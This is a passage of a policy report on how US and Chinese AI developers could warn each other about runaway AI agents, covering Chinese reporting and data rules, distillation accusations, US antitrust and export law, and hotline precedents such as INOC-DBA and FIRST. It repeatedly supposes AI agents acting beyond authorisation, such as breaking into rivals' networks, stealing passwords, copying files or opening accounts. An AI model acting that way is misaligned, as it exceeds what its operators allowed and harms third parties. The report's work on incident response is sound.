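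The measures set deadlines for informing the government and do not appear to require a company to wait for an answer before warning anyone else. In practice, though, an official who receives the report may tell the company to say nothing until he has consulted his superiors, and the foreign company would get no reply in the meantime.

The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight of AI. The law (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Regulators could use these provisions as a basis for more detailed duties on AI developers, but the amendments did not create a procedure for contacting foreign developers.

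### Secrets and data exports

Even if the reporting rules allow a message, the engineer still has to consider what is in it. Chinese law forbids anyone to send state secrets abroad without approval, and breaches can lead to prison. Most of what an AI company knows about a runaway agent is not a state secret. But a company that also works for a ministry or the armed forces may not be able to tell at night whether a log contains state secrets. Its safest course would be to prepare a form in advance that has no space for such details.

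Data-export rules are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. A company needs a security assessment by the CAC before it exports what Chinese law calls "important data", and the assessment can take 45 working days, which is too long for an emergency. But since March 2024 companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have notified them or published a description that covers it. Most companies can also export ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment. A short log of one intrusion would normally fall below that limit, but a copy of a customer's database might not.

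Who receives the log matters too. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes China's Data Security Law as requiring risk monitoring and emergency response throughout the life of data. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. If a Chinese company sent a log to OpenAI, OpenAI could pass it to the FBI. The Chinese company would not have given the FBI anything itself, but its lawyers would want to settle whether the law covers such an indirect transfer before the first call.

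An American caller may also face liability under Chinese law. The State Council's 2024 regulations on network data security (*网络数据安全管理条例*) extend liability to data processing abroad that harms China's national security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations. An American developer that admits its agent copied files from a Chinese server may be supplying evidence against itself. American law also restricts the call.

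### AI in China's emergency planning

The Chinese government has begun to prepare for AI emergencies at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

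In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued more practical guidance, a set of emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of China's general law on emergencies: preparing, monitoring, responding and recovering. Under the guidelines, companies should automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and review their own performance after an incident. The guidelines are addressed to Chinese services, so a developer that followed them would have an emergency procedure but might not know whom to contact at an American company.

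At least one developer says it has gone further. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, in a survey that it has a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It also said it has 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies, arranged by type of risk, and held at least one full emergency drill in the previous year. If these answers are accurate, Z.ai already has someone on duty to take a foreign company's call at any hour and an official to inform at the same time, the two things Alibaba Cloud most needed in 2021.

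The institute reports no comparable arrangements at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. For those companies, it cites legal duties to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. A team set up for that kind of reporting might not be much help with an AI agent that is stealing passwords.

Several proposals would strengthen the link between Chinese developers and their regulators. In September 2024 an international group of experts, including Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, called on governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, because they are more interested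 in preventing emergencies than in handling them.

The proposal concerns Chinese companies and regulators, but it could also cover foreign contacts. A developer could list in its policy the foreign duty desks it would call and the facts it would send. The regulator would then see the list months before anyone used it, in time to object and have it changed.

### Permission for each call, or permission in advance

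A cautious lawyer at a Chinese AI company could make a good case for asking officials before every call to an American one. Alibaba Cloud's warning to Apache was lawful under the published rules, but the company still lost an official partnership. MIIT never explained the decision publicly, so other companies had to guess what was allowed. Alibaba Cloud promised to do better rather than argue that it had done nothing wrong. The board feared that reports of such punishment would have a "chilling effect" on later warnings.

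In most of their data, however, Scott and colleagues found no clear effect of the 2021 rules on the number of flaws that Chinese researchers reported to foreign software companies and open-source projects. Reports to Microsoft did fall, largely because one prolific contributor, Qihoo 360, stopped reporting. Scott and colleagues considered American trade restrictions on Qihoo 360 a more convincing explanation than the rules. Their study appeared only nine months after the suspension, and public records of flaws often lag well behind the private reports, so a later decline is possible. Even so, Chinese researchers kept warning foreigners in large numbers, so either they did not need permission each time or permission was easy to get.

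This evidence is about software flaws, which are easier to report than runaway agents. Alibaba's engineer had found somebody else's mistake, so his company had little to be embarrassed about until the ministry complained. A developer with a runaway agent would be admitting its own mistake to a foreign rival, perhaps after the agent had damaged the rival's systems, and Chinese officials might object to the admission itself as well as to hearing about it late. An agent could also do serious damage in one night, whereas Apache had 15 days between the engineer's two emails. Alibaba may also have been an unusual target, since China's antitrust authorities had fined it $2.8 billion that April.

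If an AI agent were running out of control, a Chinese company would probably ask for permission before contacting a foreign one, and it might wait too long for an answer. Advance permission would therefore be more valuable for AI incidents than it would have been for Log4j. The CAC or MIIT could approve calls to a list of named duty desks, using a set form, as long as the regulator gets the same message as the foreign company. If Alibaba Cloud had copied its email of 24 November to MIIT, the ministry would have had no reason to complain that the report was late.

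Such an approval would not remove all the danger. Officials could suspend it during a political dispute, or decide afterwards that a company had disclosed too much in a particular message. They might also want to withhold a warning about a flaw that China's security services found useful. But a company that had followed an approved form could at least show that it had done what it was told, which Alibaba Cloud could not.

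If every message to Alibaba's duty desk also goes to the CAC, American engineers will leave out anything that could help Chinese officials attack other systems. This may not matter much for a runaway agent, because network addresses and account names lose most of their value once the agent stops. It would matter more if Alibaba needed to know about an unpatched flaw that the agent was exploiting, because the American company's warning could then give Chinese officials the early access that worried the board.

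## The dispute over model copying and what an American company may tell a Chinese one

American law does not generally forbid an AI developer from warning a Chinese company about an emergency, but several laws restrict or penalise particular things an engineer might say during the call. The developer's lawyers would therefore want to know what was in the message and who was receiving it. Since February 2026, American developers and the US government have publicly accused most of the leading Chinese developers of copying American models.

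### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

American developers already have a legal arrangement for warning one another. The Frontier Model Forum worked with its member companies' experts and lawyers for about a year on the scope of their March 2025 agreement and the legal protections it needed. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six American members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June.

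The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of the weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities that members may tell one another about. A weakness might be a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) or harmful material planted in the training data. Information about a threat can include who may be responsible and the technical traces they leave. A dangerous capability might be helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously.

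Only member firms can take part, and none of them is Chinese. The announcement mentions no rule about nationality, so a Chinese company could in theory apply to join the Forum. The current members would have little reason to admit one, because they now use the Forum to detect copying by Chinese companies.

The categories also fit a leaked model better than a runaway agent. Stealing a model's weights is clearly a threat to a frontier model, but an agent that has entered a rival's customer database may not have touched a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. These mainly help prevent incidents.

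### The accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. American companies mostly complain that this breaks their terms of service because, as Tech Brew's *AI’s biggest rivals unite against China* points out, US copyright law does not protect AI outputs.

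In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted to copy | How Anthropic identified it |
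|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to handle politically sensitive questions | Technical data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision | The same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

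Anthropic did not publish the account records behind these figures, so outsiders cannot easily check them. It also had a policy interest, since it argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for controls on chip exports. But other American companies reported similar activity. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of distillation.

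By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. A developer that spreads its requests across several American companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. The companies can see the whole pattern by comparing suspicious accounts and network addresses.

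The US government soon made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a White House memo of 23 April that blamed actors based mostly in China. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

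On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

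China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as common practice, including in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That response did not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further distillation attempts by several developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai).

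### Emergency calls between accuser and accused

The six accused companies include some of the most useful to reach in an emergency. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and Z.ai says it has staff on duty around the clock. Tencent and ByteDance are not among the six, so either might be an easier first partner for an American developer.

A Chinese developer would have reason to hesitate before calling Anthropic about a runaway agent, because helping to find the agent would mean sending the network addresses and accounts it was using. Anthropic used the same kinds of data to attribute distillation to Chinese companies, and it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Moonshot might fear that an honest warning would become evidence against it. The addresses could also show which data centres it rents abroad. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and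 Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A Commerce Department rule has restricted such rentals since 19 November.

The engineer making the call might also worry about being identified, since Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. Duty desks could address this by using job titles and shared keys instead of personal names.

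Some incidents would look different to each side. Suppose Moonshot tells an agent to collect training data and the agent, without authorisation, opens thousands of Claude accounts. Moonshot would call this a runaway agent, but Anthropic might well call it deliberate distillation and dismiss that explanation as an excuse. The agent's instructions would help show which account was right, but they could also confirm that Moonshot had wanted data from Claude.

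Chinese engineers have reason to doubt American messages too. The three US agencies advised developers to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. This may be a reasonable defence, but a DeepSeek engineer who has read the advice may wonder whether a technical warning from those developers is reliable.

A short warning requires little trust. If OpenAI tells Alibaba that an agent is using a certain address, Alibaba can look for that address in its own logs, and blocking it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Alibaba would need much more trust in OpenAI to shut down a customer's servers or install a software fix at its request. Companies could also promise to use the information in a warning only to deal with the incident. Such a promise might reassure Moonshot's engineers, but Anthropic could not keep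 it if a court ordered the company to hand over its records.

### Antitrust

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Officials are suspicious when competitors exchange information about prices, output or customers, because the exchange can help them avoid competing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement dealt with technical material such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it.

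American developers nevertheless remained unsure what they could share about distillation. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, attributes their caution to an exception in the 2014 statement for information that may reveal business details or affect prices. How many requests a customer sends and which services it pays for can be evidence of distillation, but they are also business details. If several competitors then closed the same customer's accounts, the customer might accuse them of organising a boycott.

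There is also no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They asked for ideas on a replacement on 23 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026).

The public argument since then has mostly been about cooperation between AI companies in general rather than calls to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a "narrow waiver" so that American companies can discuss slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward and Jonathan Kanter, current and former heads of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also think existing law leaves room for safety work.

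The warning "our agent is in your network, block this address" carries almost no antitrust risk, since it contains nothing about prices, output or customers. A standing contact is an agreement between competitors, but an agreement to exchange such warnings hardly restrains trade. The risk would increase if the caller added the date of a future release, named affected customers or proposed that both companies withdraw a product. For example, an engineer can safely say that a test has stopped, but she doesn't need to add that the next model will be a month late.

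### Export controls and the Entity List

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and explaining controlled technology over the telephone can count as an export. The rules mainly cover information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and they generally exclude what is already public. A network address, or the bare fact that an agent has entered a server, is not needed for any of those purposes, so the short warning should fall outside the rules, whichever Chinese company receives it.

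The identity of the recipient matters more once the caller adds detail. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled goods and technology need a licence. The department added the following AI developers:

- Huawei, in May 2019
- SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu, in October 2019
- Zhipu (Z.ai), in January 2025
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in March 2025

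Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times.

For these organisations, the licence requirement usually covers even ordinary technical information that an American company could freely send to most other recipients. An unpublished explanation of how the agent broke in might need a licence, as might the agent's source code or a description of how the developer trained it. The rules on hacking tools exempt information exchanged to repair a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, but this does not by itself remove the separate licence requirement for listed companies.

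Z.ai is an awkward partner because it seems well prepared to answer a call at night, but an American engineer would need to be especially careful about what she told it. The restriction applies to what Americans export to the company, so it did not prevent Hugging Face from using Z.ai's published model in July.

If a model leaked, its developer could send Z.ai a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, which would let Z.ai recognise the file but not reconstruct the model. Sending a technical account of what makes the model unusually capable would be much riskier.

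### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects private companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyber threat, or ways to defend against one, with each other or the government. To qualify, a company must follow the law's rules, which include removing unnecessary personal information. The law also exempts this kind of sharing from antitrust law.

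An address to block would normally qualify as a sign of a cyber threat. But the law may not protect sharing it with a Chinese developer, because it excludes "foreign powers", a term that includes entities a foreign government directs and controls. A privately owned Chinese developer isn't automatically a foreign power, but an American lawyer could not be certain how a court would treat a company with close ties to Beijing. Details about the developer's business plans or unrelated customers would not be protected in any case.

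The law may also expire soon. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law until 2035. Thirty-five business associations support this (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*), but the Senate failed in July to begin debating its own version of the bill. Senator Rand Paul also insists that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

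If the law lapsed again, a warning would not become illegal, but the company would lose a defence against lawsuits, and its lawyers would have to decide whether the 2014 statement was reassuring enough on antitrust.

### Lawsuits, securities rules and the FTC

Lawsuits are the risk that a company cannot avoid by keeping its warning short. American courts normally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the word "our" in a message that begins "our agent is in your network" could help the victim prove who was responsible. The main federal law against hacking lets victims sue for some losses, but it generally requires intentional access. A developer could argue that it never intended the agent to enter the network, though that argument would help less against a claim that it had been careless.

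Leaving out the word would satisfy a lawyer but make the warning much less useful, because the receiving engineers need to know whether the caller can stop the agent or is just passing on a tip. The caller would do better to say that the agent appears to be the developer's own and that the investigation is continuing. Guesses about the cause, admissions that staff ignored earlier signs and promises to pay for the damage would add to the legal risk without helping anyone block an address.

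A company that stays silent also takes a legal risk. If a developer discovers the intrusion on Monday and warns the victim on Thursday, the victim can seek compensation for three days of damage that a telephone call might have prevented. Even a cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to approve an early warning.

Securities law applies mainly to listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. A 2023 rule gives these companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers incidents on the company's own systems, so an agent that only entered someone else's network may not trigger it. Sending the short warning does not start the four-day period, but the warning can later show when the company knew of the problem.

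A separate rule limits what listed companies may tell selected investors and market professionals before telling the public. A security engineer at Alibaba is normally neither, but she could still trade illegally on what she learned or pass it to someone who would. This is another reason to leave out the expected cost of the incident and its effect on the next product launch.

In late September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their agents that summer. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, and it can demand internal documents. Sending the short warning would not break any rule the FTC enforces, but investigators could ask for a copy. They would be more interested if the engineer had added that an advertised safeguard was switched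 off, or that staff had known about the fault for weeks. An investigation may therefore make companies write less, though a record of prompt warnings could also help them show they had acted responsibly.

### Political exposure

Removing details from the message does little to satisfy politicians, who may object to the contact itself. The House committee on China has already taken evidence on distillation. In written testimony for an April hearing, Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese developers of it. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that members of Congress are also considering penalties for companies that copy American models unfairly.

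No emergency contacts between AI companies are publicly known, so it is unsurprising that no congressional committee appears to have investigated them. If OpenAI warned DeepSeek about a runaway agent, a member of Congress might ask why OpenAI was helping to protect a company it had accused of stealing from it. OpenAI could justify the warning by saying that its own agent was causing the damage, but admitting this would be embarrassing.

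Sending CAISI a copy of the message would help show that OpenAI had nothing to hide. The September agreement between Washington and Beijing also helps, since a company could say it was doing on a small scale what the president had agreed to do between governments. Neither would fully protect a company during an election campaign or a new dispute over chips. The company could brief the committee before any emergency, when it would be explaining a list of duty desks rather than an intrusion.

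### Proposed remedies

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says it wants clearer frameworks and protections for voluntary sharing, but it does not propose a legal arrangement for calls to Chinese companies. Most other proposals also concern American companies, so they would need changes to cover an emergency contact in China.

Agency guidance would be the easiest to obtain. Woodward has offered AI developers a meeting, and the Justice Department has a business review procedure, in which a company describes its plans and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge them. An American developer could submit the exact message it proposed to send. But a favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs, and it would cover only antitrust, which is one of the smallest risks for a short warning.

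A safe harbour written into law could do more. The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff have proposed covers only antitrust. An older law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Congress could instead protect the act of warning and prevent victims from using the warning as evidence. Victims could still sue over the break-in using their own logs. But an American law would not protect the developer in a Chinese court.

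The politics are difficult because AI companies have sought a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a Canadian developer, also objects to a few companies writing the rules while protected by a waiver. Neither objection applies very well to a telephone call about a runaway agent, so supporters of emergency contacts would do better to keep their request separate from the debate over a slowdown.

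The Commerce Department could license American companies in advance to send emergency warnings to AI developers on the Entity List. It set a precedent after listing Huawei in 2019, when it temporarily allowed American companies to keep telling Huawei about security flaws in its equipment. In 2020 it replaced this with a narrower permanent permission. Nobody seems to have publicly proposed a similar licence for AI warnings. Applying for a licence for each incident would take far too long. Companies could use a general permission at any hour, but it could be withdrawn in the next trade dispute and would not reduce the risk of lawsuits.

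A fixed message form needs no new law. It could have fields only for the basic facts of the incident, the addresses to block and a number to call back. Lawyers could approve the form months in advance, and engineers would have no space to speculate about blame or mention a product launch.

The form would work well for the first message but less well for the conversation that follows. The receiving engineers will soon ask how the agent got in, and an honest answer may describe an unpublished flaw. The lawyers could decide beforehand which follow-up answers an engineer may give each company on the contact list. She might have to tell Z.ai only which server to disconnect, and wait to explain why until the Commerce Department had granted a licence.

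## Direct lines between operators in other industries

Companies in other industries have warned one another across borders for decades, through arrangements they largely run themselves. Internet operators have had their own telephone network, computer security teams belong to a worldwide forum called FIRST, and nuclear power companies founded an association with members on both sides of the Cold War.

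### A telephone network for internet operators

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If an engineer in Karachi enters a wrong setting, his network may receive traffic meant for a company in California. The company can see which network is causing the trouble, but it needs the engineer in Karachi to correct the setting.

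INOC-DBA (Inter-Network Operations Center Dial-By-ASN) was meant to connect those two people. A network operations centre is the control room from which a company runs its network. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, opened the system in 2002 with help from the equipment maker Cisco. No single accident seems to have prompted it. When Brazil's research network, RNP, joined in May 2004, its *Hotline to network operation centers* gave a faster response to crises and security incidents as the reason.

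An autonomous system number (ASN) identifies a network in the data that operators exchange about routes, and on the INOC-DBA hotline it was also the network's telephone number. An engineer with a routing problem therefore already had the other network's number, even if he didn't know its name or country. Packet Clearing House's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A* explains that dialling its ASN, 3856, rings every hotline phone in the organisation, while adding a star and the extension 939 rings only that of Bill Woodcock, its head. Some extensions were the same everywhere. LACNIC's *INOC-DBA* (2015) gives 100 for the control room and 800 for the security response team.

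Each company decided who answered its hotline phones. Wayne Gustavus, an engineer at the American carrier Verizon, put phones in the control room for internet traffic, with the team that took over harder problems, and on his own desk. John Todd of Packet Clearing House wrote in *PCH.net questions and thoughts* (Todd, 2015) that the hotline let callers quickly get past receptionists and reach someone with the authority and access to fix a fault.

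Packet Clearing House left most of the vetting to the registries that assign network numbers. A new user gave the company's network number, and staff made a single check of that number and the company's name against registry records, according to *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System* (Upadhaya, 2008). The first person approved could then add colleagues. Because nobody could call in from an ordinary telephone, callers were "pre-screened for clue", as Packet Clearing House put it, and users valued the hotline for this.

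Verifying who was calling was harder. Gaurab Raj Upadhaya, who operated the hotline, reported in an earlier *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System* (2006) that he wanted every phone to authenticate itself, but users kept asking him to wait. Two AI companies would need stricter authentication for a call asking one of them to disconnect a customer. Packet Clearing House's description of the service also contains no rules on what the person answering may repeat. Operators could probably manage without such rules because most routing data is public.

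### Who joined and who answered

According to *INOC-DBA SIP Proxy FAQ* (Upadhaya, 2005), about 500 internet providers and carriers had connected by January 2005, and the phones had reached all seven continents. By August 2008 the database held more than 1,600 users, though Upadhaya admitted that many were not available around the clock. It helped that some phones were given away. In Sweden and Western Australia, the organisations that ran internet exchanges gave one to every participant.

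There is little sign that the hotline reached China. Packet Clearing House advertised a list of participating carriers, exchanges and associations in 2008, and none was Chinese. Foreign engineers who needed to reach a Chinese counterpart sometimes asked on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). In a February 2005 discussion there, one engineer repeated a description of the Chinese engineers at regional meetings as "clueless". Crocker (2005), in *ChinaNet Contacts*, replied that this was no longer true of all of China Telecom, whose operations differed enormously between provinces. Tinka (2011), in *AS9929*, publicly asked for anyone at China Netcom "with some clue" to write to him. He did not mention the hotline, but he probably would not have needed to post the request if it had worked for that network.

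China Telecom has since publicly committed to communicating. *China Telecom*, a profile published by the industry routing-security initiative MANRS, lists the carrier as facilitating communication and coordination between network operators worldwide. Evidently, a Chinese state-owned company can make such a promise to foreigners, at least about routing.

Evidence of use is mixed. In *Anyone heard of INOC-DBA?* (Henry, 2006), a message in another NANOG discussion, Gustavus said that his few calls had been "quite successful" and much faster than going through the other provider's usual contact channels. For Bob Evans, a chief technology officer whose question prompted Todd's 2015 account, the phone never rang, nobody answered the few times he needed help, and he began ignoring it.

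The best figures come from Brazil, where the national internet organisation, NIC.br, had supported a separate branch of the hotline since 2005 and lent phones to networks that needed them. By November 2015 the branch had 845 users at 607 networks, who made 69 calls a day, according to LACNIC. If those calls had been spread evenly, each network would have received one about every nine days. There were 578 extensions for control rooms but only 80 for security teams, so a caller with a security problem would often have reached the wrong specialists.

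A year earlier, NIC.br's *Status e Planos INOC-DBA* (2014) had reported that more than half of participants' phones were switched off. About 150 requests to join were waiting, and the branch had trouble connecting to the international system. An emergency phone that seldom rings is easy to unplug. AI companies would have even fewer emergencies to call about, so they would need regular test calls.

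NANOG (2006) also includes an engineer's complaint that the equipment made it hard to forward calls to whoever was on duty, and that a telephone running over the internet was a poor way to report that the internet had failed. In May 2005, a routing failure and a fault at an internet exchange had already taken the hotline's server offline repeatedly. An AI developer should likewise keep its duty desk off any system that its own agents could reach, since an agent with administrator access might read the messages or block them.

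A lack of money hurt the hotline more than politics did. *PCH INOC DBA* (Woodcock, 2015) described it in February 2015 as "in very active use" but short of funds. It had two full-time staff but needed nearly four, and new users could not sign up because the registration software had broken. Sign-ups were still not working in September, when Todd explained that staff had moved from supporting the old system to building its replacement.

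It is uncertain whether anyone still answers the hotline. The last dated evidence of it in operation is from November 2015. An undated biography of Woodcock in Packet Clearing House's *Our People* describes it in the present tense, while another from the International Institute of Communications uses the past tense and says it linked more than three thousand internet providers. Undated teaching material from NIC.br lists it among the organisation's services.

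When cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007 during a dispute with Russia, NSP-Sec, a closed group of network security engineers, sent two liaisons to the Estonian national response team. One of them was Bill Woodcock, according to IEEE's *Bill Woodcock*. The engineers already knew one another, which probably mattered more than the equipment they used to talk.

### FIRST, the forum of security response teams

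FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, grew out of early attacks by worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The Morris worm of November 1988 disabled a substantial part of the internet and led to an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Other organisations then set up their own teams. When a worm spread through NASA's network in October 1989, those teams struggled to coordinate across organisations and time zones, and they founded FIRST the following year. It now has more than 700 member teams from companies, governments and universities.

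The teams provide their own staff. FIRST has a small secretariat and many volunteers but no central emergency desk, so members contact each other directly for help. FIRST's directory gives contact details, which can include an emergency number, and members exchange encryption keys so that a recipient can check that a message is genuine. An applicant normally needs two members to sponsor it, and a sponsor visits to see how the team works and protects confidential material. This process vets applicants much more thoroughly than checking a company's name against a registry.

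FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share information. Recipients may not share red information with anyone else. They may share amber information with colleagues, and usually clients, who need it, and green information within the wider security community. Clear information has no sharing restrictions. The labels depend on trust and do not override the law. If Google sent Alibaba a red message about a serious attack, Alibaba might still have to report the incident to Chinese regulators within hours.

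FIRST's ethical guidelines also include a duty to acknowledge, which means a team should answer enquiries promptly, even if only to confirm receipt. The guidelines are voluntary, and a company that ignored a message would probably harm only its reputation. That risk may be enough to get an answer from security teams that depend on one another.

How well these contacts work is hard to show, because teams seldom publish their conversations. FIRST's member teams do the responding in major breaches, so TechNode (2019) overstated FIRST's own role when it described the organization as having become a first responder. Still, companies keep paying to belong and sending people to its meetings, which suggests they find the contacts useful.

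### How FIRST lost Huawei

In 2019 FIRST's members included Cisco, Google, Apple, Alibaba and Huawei, one of Cisco's largest competitors. Huawei sells network equipment around the world, so it often needs to warn foreign customers about flaws in its products and learn about attacks on them.

FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, four months after the company was added to the Entity List. It acted on legal advice after further changes to the export rules in August, according to FierceTelecom's *Huawei has been temporarily suspended from membership*. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) attributed the suspension to uncertainty about whether the information that members shared could count as an export of restricted technology. Because FIRST is an American non-profit corporation, this was a legal concern for FIRST as well as its members.

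FIRST did not want to suspend Huawei. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that everyone should work to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders, and that companies such as Huawei should be able to participate. TechNode warned that the suspension could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk. Many of those users were outside China, including customers of European and African telephone companies.

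FIRST suspended Huawei even though the Commerce Department still allowed members to tell the company about flaws in its equipment. Members also discuss attackers' methods, other companies' flaws and tools for investigating break-ins, and the permission did not clearly cover much of this. A US licence for emergency warnings to Z.ai would therefore have to cover follow-up questions too, or a lawyer might still recommend leaving Z.ai off the list.

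The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which draws up technical standards for the internet, had faced the same legal question in May. *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) acknowledged that the IETF's American legal entity had to comply. But the IETF develops its standards in public, and export rules largely exempt published information. FIRST could not rely on that exemption for confidential messages. AI companies would have the same difficulty, because they need confidentiality to be willing to talk, but it makes it harder to argue that they are not exporting anything.

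After the suspension removed Huawei from a forum, an American engineer who knew someone at the company could still call them and share information that needed no licence. OpenAI and Alibaba would therefore benefit from exchanging phone numbers directly, even if an industry body keeps the main list.

Ransomware.live, a website that tracks ransomware gangs, included Huawei's product security team in a list of Chinese response teams in June 2026, but this does not prove that FIRST had readmitted it. Ransomware.live's *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, updated that July, gives FIRST as the source for Alibaba, China Mobile, the national response team and the camera maker Dahua, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in October 2019. If that list is up to date, FIRST has found a way to keep at least one Entity List company as a member, but Ransomware.live may have copied old records.

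Google also belongs to FIRST, so it and Alibaba, two frontier developers in different countries, may already have each other's security contacts, though nothing indicates that they have agreed to use them for runaway agents. The people who receive reports of flaws in Alibaba's products may not know who is running its AI tests or have permission to stop those tests.

FIRST went further in March 2022, when it suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members after Russia invaded Ukraine. Responders in those countries lost access to the forum during cyberattacks connected with the war. Supporters of the suspension could argue that some Russian teams had close ties to the state behind the attacks. But it also confirmed that vetting by other engineers does not protect a member from a break between governments.

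### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

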